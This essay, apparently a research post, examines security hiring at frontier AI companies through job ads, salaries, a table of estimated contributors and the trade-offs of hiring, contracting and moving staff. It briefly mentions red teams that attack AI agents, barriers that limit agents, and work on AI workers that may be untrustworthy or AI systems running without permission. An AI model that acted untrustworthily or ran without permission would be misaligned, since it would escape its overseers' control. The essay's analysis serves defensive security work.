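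These figures cover only the jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good, not all of the companies' hiring. Suppose an AI company advertises ten jobs in security, ten in safety research and 80 in areas such as sales and product development. If 80,000 Hours lists only the first 20, security will make up half of the company's jobs on the board but a tenth of its vacancies. The comparison with other employers has a similar flaw, since almost every job at an AI safety charity might qualify, even one in accounting.

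The number of postings also doesn't exactly match the number of people hired, because a company may hire ten people through one posting or advertise the same job twice. Still, 314 security postings in three years is about two a week, whereas Open Philanthropy had struggled to fill a single position in 2018 and 2019. The postings came from more than one company, and security's share was 45.5 per cent at Anthropic and about 51 per cent at the other five together.

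### Twelve jobs

Recent advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the work in more detail. Some of the jobs involve protecting the weights directly. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) would design and maintain the cryptographic systems that protect weights and training data ("staff" is a rank above senior engineer). OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* would work on everything from data-centre hardware to the storage of the weights. One typical project is to encrypt checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* would build barriers around AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, to limit the damage they could do.

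Other jobs deal with intruders and insiders. OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* would manage several small teams that look for attackers, and take command during serious incidents. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* would write the rules that flag suspicious access and give evidence to the company's lawyers and HR department. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* would interview employees and search logs. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) would look after employees' laptops, phones and logins.

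The remaining five people would look for weaknesses and get them fixed. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* and Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) would each attack their own employer's AI agents. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Senior Software Engineer, Product Security, DeepMind* (2026) would review products, handle flaws that outsiders report and take turns on call. Anthropic's *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) would estimate how serious each known risk is and recommend whether to fix it now, fix it later or accept it.

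| Job | Experience | Degree | Clearance or certificate | Salary, before bonus and shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, detection and response lead | 10+ years in cybersecurity | None named | Top Secret, or willing and eligible to get it | $347,000–490,000 |
| Anthropic, software security | 8+ years in software engineering, with deep security expertise | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named | $405,000–485,000 |
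| Anthropic, risk engineering | 8+ years in software or security engineering | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named | $320,000–405,000 |
| Google DeepMind, product security | 8 years of coding, 5 in application security, 5 in security operations | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named | $207,000–300,000 |
| OpenAI, offensive security | 7+ years | None named | None named | $347,000–490,000 |
| Anthropic, application security | 7+ years preferred | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named | $320,000–485,000 |
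| Anthropic, insider risk | 5–8 years | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named | $245,000–305,000 |
| OpenAI, insider threats | 5+ years | None named | None named | $266,000–385,000 |
| Google DeepMind, red team | 5 years | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named | $174,000–253,000 |
| Anthropic, corporate security | No number given | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named | $320,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI, agent security | No number given | None named | None named | $266,000–445,000 |
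| OpenAI, infrastructure security | No number given | None named | None named | $266,000–445,000 |

When the companies specify years of experience, they ask for at least five. The three jobs without a number also call for experienced people. For agent security, OpenAI wants deep expertise in isolating software and a record of running secure, reliable services. It expects the new engineer to contribute usefully from the first day. Anthropic describes its corporate security job as senior.

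Requirements for years of work may appear so often partly because recruiters can check them easily. Other requirements describe the work better. For corporate security, Anthropic would like someone who has already imposed a new restriction on many users. This person would have used data to find out whose work the restriction would interrupt, introduced it in stages, and given those people another way to do their jobs before enforcing it. Research fellows can hardly get this experience during a fellowship because they have no users.

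### What the companies don't ask for

None of the twelve advertisements mentions the CISSP, the OSCP or any other certificate. Anthropic does name certificates for a different job, collecting intelligence, but they concern threat assessment, physical protection and investigations. If the companies considered a CISSP strong evidence of skill, at least one of the twelve advertisements would probably have mentioned it, though the companies may still be pleased to see one on a CV.

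None of these jobs strictly requires a degree, and none of the advertisements asks for published research. Most of the jobs don't require having worked on AI either. Anthropic tells potential insider-risk investigators that they need no previous experience in AI. The two exceptions are the jobs attacking AI agents. Google DeepMind, for example, wants its red-teamer to have developed attacks on generative models. So the companies generally hire as if 80,000 Hours were right that security people can learn the necessary AI on the job. Their hiring is better evidence than a careers adviser's opinion, because a company that is wrong about this has to deal with the consequences.

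None of the advertisements clearly requires experience of defending against a state, although RAND asks for experience with advanced persistent threats from SL3 upwards. Anthropic lists knowledge of state attackers' methods as a bonus for the insider-risk investigator, and OpenAI wants its detection lead to build defences against the strongest adversaries. The companies may ask about this experience in interviews, or may already employ enough people who have it. They may also have found too few candidates with it to fill the jobs if they required it.

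Companies also don't always insist on the qualifications they advertise. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every one. OpenAI requires its *Offensive Security Engineer*, whose job is to attack hardware, to have either seven years' experience or "exceptional accomplishments demonstrating equivalent expertise". A 22-year-old who had found serious flaws in several widely used chips could reasonably apply. She would have proved her skill through public results, much as an alignment researcher does, but people who are good at keeping a network secure have less public evidence of their skill.

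### Researchers need less security experience

Google DeepMind's advertisements illustrate the difference between operators and researchers. The advertisement for the product security engineer requires five years in application security and five in security operations, though presumably the same years can count for both. *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years in software but only two in security and privacy, and lists publications in AI as an advantage. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research.

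A former MATS fellow with three years of machine-learning research could therefore meet the minimum for the alignment job. The same fellow would need at least two years in security for the security research job and at least five for the product security job. This comparison covers only one company, and part of the difference in required experience is because the product security job is more senior.

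DeepMind is harder to compare with Anthropic and OpenAI because it belongs to Google. According to an older version of its red-team advertisement, *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team*, the team relies on Google's central staff to protect the underlying systems, so it can concentrate on models and agents. Someone who wants to protect the data centres that DeepMind uses might have to apply to another part of Google. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, but they have no parent company to provide a security department.

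### First jobs and automation

AI is already doing some of the work that beginners in security used to learn from. On Anthropic's application security team, Claude, the company's AI model, does the first check of flaws reported by outsiders, drafts fixes, and helps with design reviews. Engineers handle the difficult reports and decide what matters, work that Anthropic calls "the judgment layer".

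Checking reports of security flaws teaches junior analysts to tell a dangerous flaw from a harmless one described dramatically. If Claude sends staff only the hardest reports, Anthropic needs people who can already judge hard cases. Anthropic can hire them today because other employers trained them, but those employers may automate the same work.

This isn't yet true everywhere, since the Google DeepMind product security engineer would still sort reports of flaws herself. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* in Sydney, Tokyo and Singapore sets no minimum number of years, though applicants need hands-on experience of detecting threats or responding to incidents. Part of the job is to automate repetitive work. A company could train a beginner in such a team by having her check a sample of the AI's decisions, but none of these advertisements describes a job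 like that.

### Clearances for government contracts

Only one of the twelve jobs, at OpenAI, calls for a security clearance, and the company would accept someone willing and eligible to get one. Other advertisements usually list a clearance as an advantage. Examples are Anthropic's advertisement for work on government compliance and Google DeepMind's for *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense*, a job that includes stopping outsiders from copying models.

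Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, however, should already have a Top Secret clearance, because she would manage other employees' clearances. Her team also manages Anthropic's facility clearances, so Anthropic has overcome the obstacle that stops an ordinary fellowship from getting its participants cleared. She would be only the second person hired for the team.

A former intelligence officer who joins Anthropic might keep using her clearance if she works on a classified contract. But the company maintains these clearances to do classified government work, and they don't automatically allow the people who guard the model weights to see secret warnings about attackers.

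### A small pool of people

Chaver estimates that about 120 people (40 to 60 full-time equivalents) have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with catastrophic risk in mind. She listed the organisations involved and estimated how many people at each had contributed. Her ranges for the separate areas add up to 88 to 150 people, with a midpoint of 119.

| Area | Estimated contributors |
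|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models and training data | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use powerful models and chips | 2–10 |
| Verifying what computing power is used for | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers that may be untrustworthy | 5–15 |
| Stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

Chaver excludes work that already gets more attention. For comparison, she estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, against AI-assisted attacks. She warns that her shallow investigation probably missed independent and unpublished work, and says the views are her own, not her employer's.

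Chaver's estimate of 120 people looks too low to include AI companies' whole security departments, since Anthropic's alone was about to double from a few dozen people in early 2024. Chaver probably counts people who advance the field, and not everyone who keeps an AI company's systems safe from day to day. An engineer who manages Anthropic's laptops may not be among the 120, even though mistakes in her work could let a thief in. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how many people are developing new protections than to how many are needed to run them.

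According to Chaver, the scarcest people include mid-career security engineers, people who know machine-learning systems in depth, and people who can write standards or persuade governments and companies to adopt them. She does not rank these groups. She considers academic security researchers useful too, but warns that it isn't always easy to involve them in projects that companies will use.

AI companies can get experienced engineers by hiring them, paying specialist firms for their time, or moving their own staff into security. For example, a company that decides to encrypt all its checkpoints within six months needs someone to choose the encryption and decide who can use the keys, without making researchers wait hours to reload a model. The company could use any of the three routes, but each has different problems.

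### Hiring from technology companies and government

An engineer from a large cloud provider may have done something similar for thousands of customers. She knows which parts are likely to go wrong, and she can stay to maintain the system. She is also expensive. Anthropic offers at least $405,000 a year for a software security engineer with eight years' experience. That is $105,000 more than the top salary for Google DeepMind's product security job, which also asks for eight years of coding, though bonuses and shares could narrow the gap. Anthropic also pays more for experience. Its less senior job, *Senior Software Security Engineer*, requires at least five years and pays $320,000 to $405,000.

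Even a salary of $485,000 a year may be modest for a frontier AI company. RAND cited a cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, enough to pay an engineer that salary for about 160 years. The shortage of suitable people is a bigger problem than their pay. If Anthropic hires a security engineer from Google DeepMind, Anthropic's model weights become safer but DeepMind's become less safe, at least until DeepMind replaces her.

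Recruitment can also be slow. Anthropic first published its application security advertisement in January 2025 and was still updating it 19 months later. A growing company may hire repeatedly through one advertisement, so this doesn't show that Anthropic failed to find anyone. But a company still has to find and interview each new engineer, wait for her old employer to release her, and give her time to learn its systems. In the checkpoint example, she might well arrive in January, with half of the six months gone.

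Jason Clinton came to Anthropic this way after leading a security team at Google. OpenAI's requirements for its detection lead suggest that it wants someone similar, who has already built teams around the world. Only 6 per cent of the 349 leadership jobs on the 80,000 Hours board had the security tag, but companies probably fill many senior security jobs without advertising them.

Government is the other main source of security staff. An intelligence analyst may have watched a state break into dozens of networks, which few people at a cloud provider have seen. AI companies can easily outbid the government, where even mid-career analysts earn far less than $400,000.

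When an AI company hires someone with ten years' experience from a government security agency, the agency can't replace her quickly. GCHQ trainees take 18 months to qualify even as junior operators. If she had been protecting a power grid or a hospital system, the public would lose some protection so that a private company could gain it.

How much this matters depends on whom the companies hire. Very few of the world's approximately five million security workers have dealt with the most capable states, and the AI companies want the same people as the agencies do. A few hundred postings over three years can therefore matter, even though they are negligible beside the whole workforce. Protecting frontier models from foreign governments is arguably in the public interest too, and some analysts may do more good at OpenAI than in their old jobs. But neither the company nor the analyst has much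 reason to check whether that is true in her case, since she gets a large pay rise and the company gets an experienced analyst.

Smaller AI safety organisations lose candidates too. BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers in the field, all at organisations with fewer than 50 people. These organisations also wanted staff with a strong record who could work independently, but they could not match the salaries of big technology companies, so they looked for people with motives other than money. BlueDot has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes its own free course as a good way to demonstrate such motives, but the difference in pay is real.

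This competition could hurt the AI companies themselves. According to Chaver, security staff inside these companies mostly work on urgent, short-term problems, and few outside organisations are turning longer-term proposals into working technology. An engineer who could have spent three years designing better protection for AI chips may instead spend them closing gaps in the company's network. The company needs both kinds of work, but it sees the benefit of fixing its network much sooner.

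A company also has to choose well among the applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI now have security staff who can judge technical answers, an advantage that Open Philanthropy lacked. Anthropic gives application security candidates a practical test in which they work out how someone could attack a system. For risk engineering, it wants someone who can estimate how likely and how serious an unclear problem is, and who changes their mind when the evidence changes. An interviewer could test that by describing an incident, asking for a decision, and then revealing a fact that contradicts it.

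It is much harder to test how someone will behave after 18 months of pressure to grant exceptions. References from former colleagues help, unless the work was secret. Hiring mistakes are also unusually hard to notice before they cause harm. A poor salesperson soon misses her targets, but a security engineer who stores the keys to model checkpoints insecurely may look competent until somebody steals a model.

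### Paying specialist firms

An AI company can buy some expertise without hiring anyone. Chaver describes two kinds of firm. A consultancy such as Amodo Design builds projects to a specification. This might mean building a prototype that convinces officials an idea is feasible, or one that a data-centre operator could later produce on a larger scale. A start-up such as Irregular develops security technology to sell to many customers.

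Contractors can be cheaper than employees for a short job. The reader who doubted Open Philanthropy's difficulties in 2019 thought a good cloud security specialist might cost a little over $200 an hour. At $200, a full year of 2,080 hours costs $416,000, about the same as the salary of Anthropic's software security engineer, but six weeks costs $48,000. Someone who understands AI infrastructure and state attackers would surely charge more today. A contractor is still cheaper when the company needs a rare skill for a few weeks, for example to test whether a new chip leaks information.

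An outside firm with available staff can also start sooner than a new employee. In the checkpoint example, the firm could review the design in October and try to steal the keys in February, while the company's own engineers do the work in between. Outside testers are also useful because people who design a system often miss their own mistakes.

The main risk is that contractors would need access to the systems that store the checkpoints in order to encrypt them, and every laptop they bring gives a thief another way in. A firm that serves several AI companies would also be an attractive target, because one break-in could reveal the weaknesses of them all. The AI company can reduce this risk by having contractors work only on its own machines and monitoring what they do, but then it needs experienced staff to supervise them.

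Specialist firms may also sell what most customers will buy, and Chaver notes that this can be far from SL5. A start-up with ten customers at SL2 and one that wants SL5 will probably build the SL2 product first. Its technology also has to fit the AI companies' systems, which outsiders can't easily see, so she advises such firms to get feedback from those companies or hire people who have worked there.

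If the firm succeeds, several companies will benefit from the same engineers. A specialist in attacks on chips might have only two months of work in her field each year at Anthropic and spend the rest of her time on other problems. At a firm, she could test the hardware of four or five AI companies in a year. This makes better use of a scarce specialist than hiring her away from a competitor, as long as she never has to make decisions about live incidents at several companies at once.

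### Moving existing staff

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, after incidents during tests of its models. It could not have recruited that many people from outside in one month. The engineers already worked for the company, knew its software and had colleagues who could vouch for them. In the checkpoint example, one of these engineers might know on the first day which programs save checkpoints and which researchers keep extra copies.

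The transfer probably cost Anthropic more than it appears to. If the 150 engineers earn about as much as Anthropic's risk engineers, their salaries come to between $48 million and $61 million a year. Anthropic was already paying those salaries, so the added cost is the value of the product work the engineers are no longer doing, which in a fast-growing company could be far more than their pay. Managers will want them back when the incidents seem less urgent.

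The figure of 150 also overstates how many people went into security, because it counts those who went into reliability and privacy. These subjects overlap with security but aren't the same. For example, a reliability engineer might keep a second copy of the weights so that training can continue after a fire, but a security engineer would then have to guard that copy too.

Most of these engineers presumably had not been security specialists. Clinton's retraining programme at Google took 18 months, so people who started a similar one in August 2026 would finish in February 2028. In the meantime they could make dangerous mistakes. For example, an engineer new to security might encrypt every checkpoint but store the keys on the same server, where an intruder could use them to read everything.

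But engineers who aren't security specialists can do most of the work on many improvements. When a red team finds the same flaw in 80 programs, somebody has to fix all 80 and make sure they still run. A product engineer can do that well once a specialist has explained the problem and checked the first few repairs. Anthropic asks its software security engineers to build tools that let other engineers work safely "without becoming security experts themselves". A transfer on this scale makes much more sense if such tools already exist.

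Newcomers still need specialists to supervise them. If each specialist can closely supervise five people, 150 newcomers need 30 specialists, who then have less time for their own work. Anthropic's security team has grown a great deal since early 2024, but the transfer could still have left its most experienced people answering questions for much of the autumn. With fewer supervisors, the company could restrict newcomers to repairs that are easy to check and undo, and leave decisions about keys and access to specialists.

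An engineer who stays in security for two years may become a capable operator, because he will see which of his repairs last and which ones his former colleagues work around. One who returns to product work after three months will have had about as much time as a MATS fellow, but he will have worked on live systems, and the people who have to use his changes will be able to reach him.
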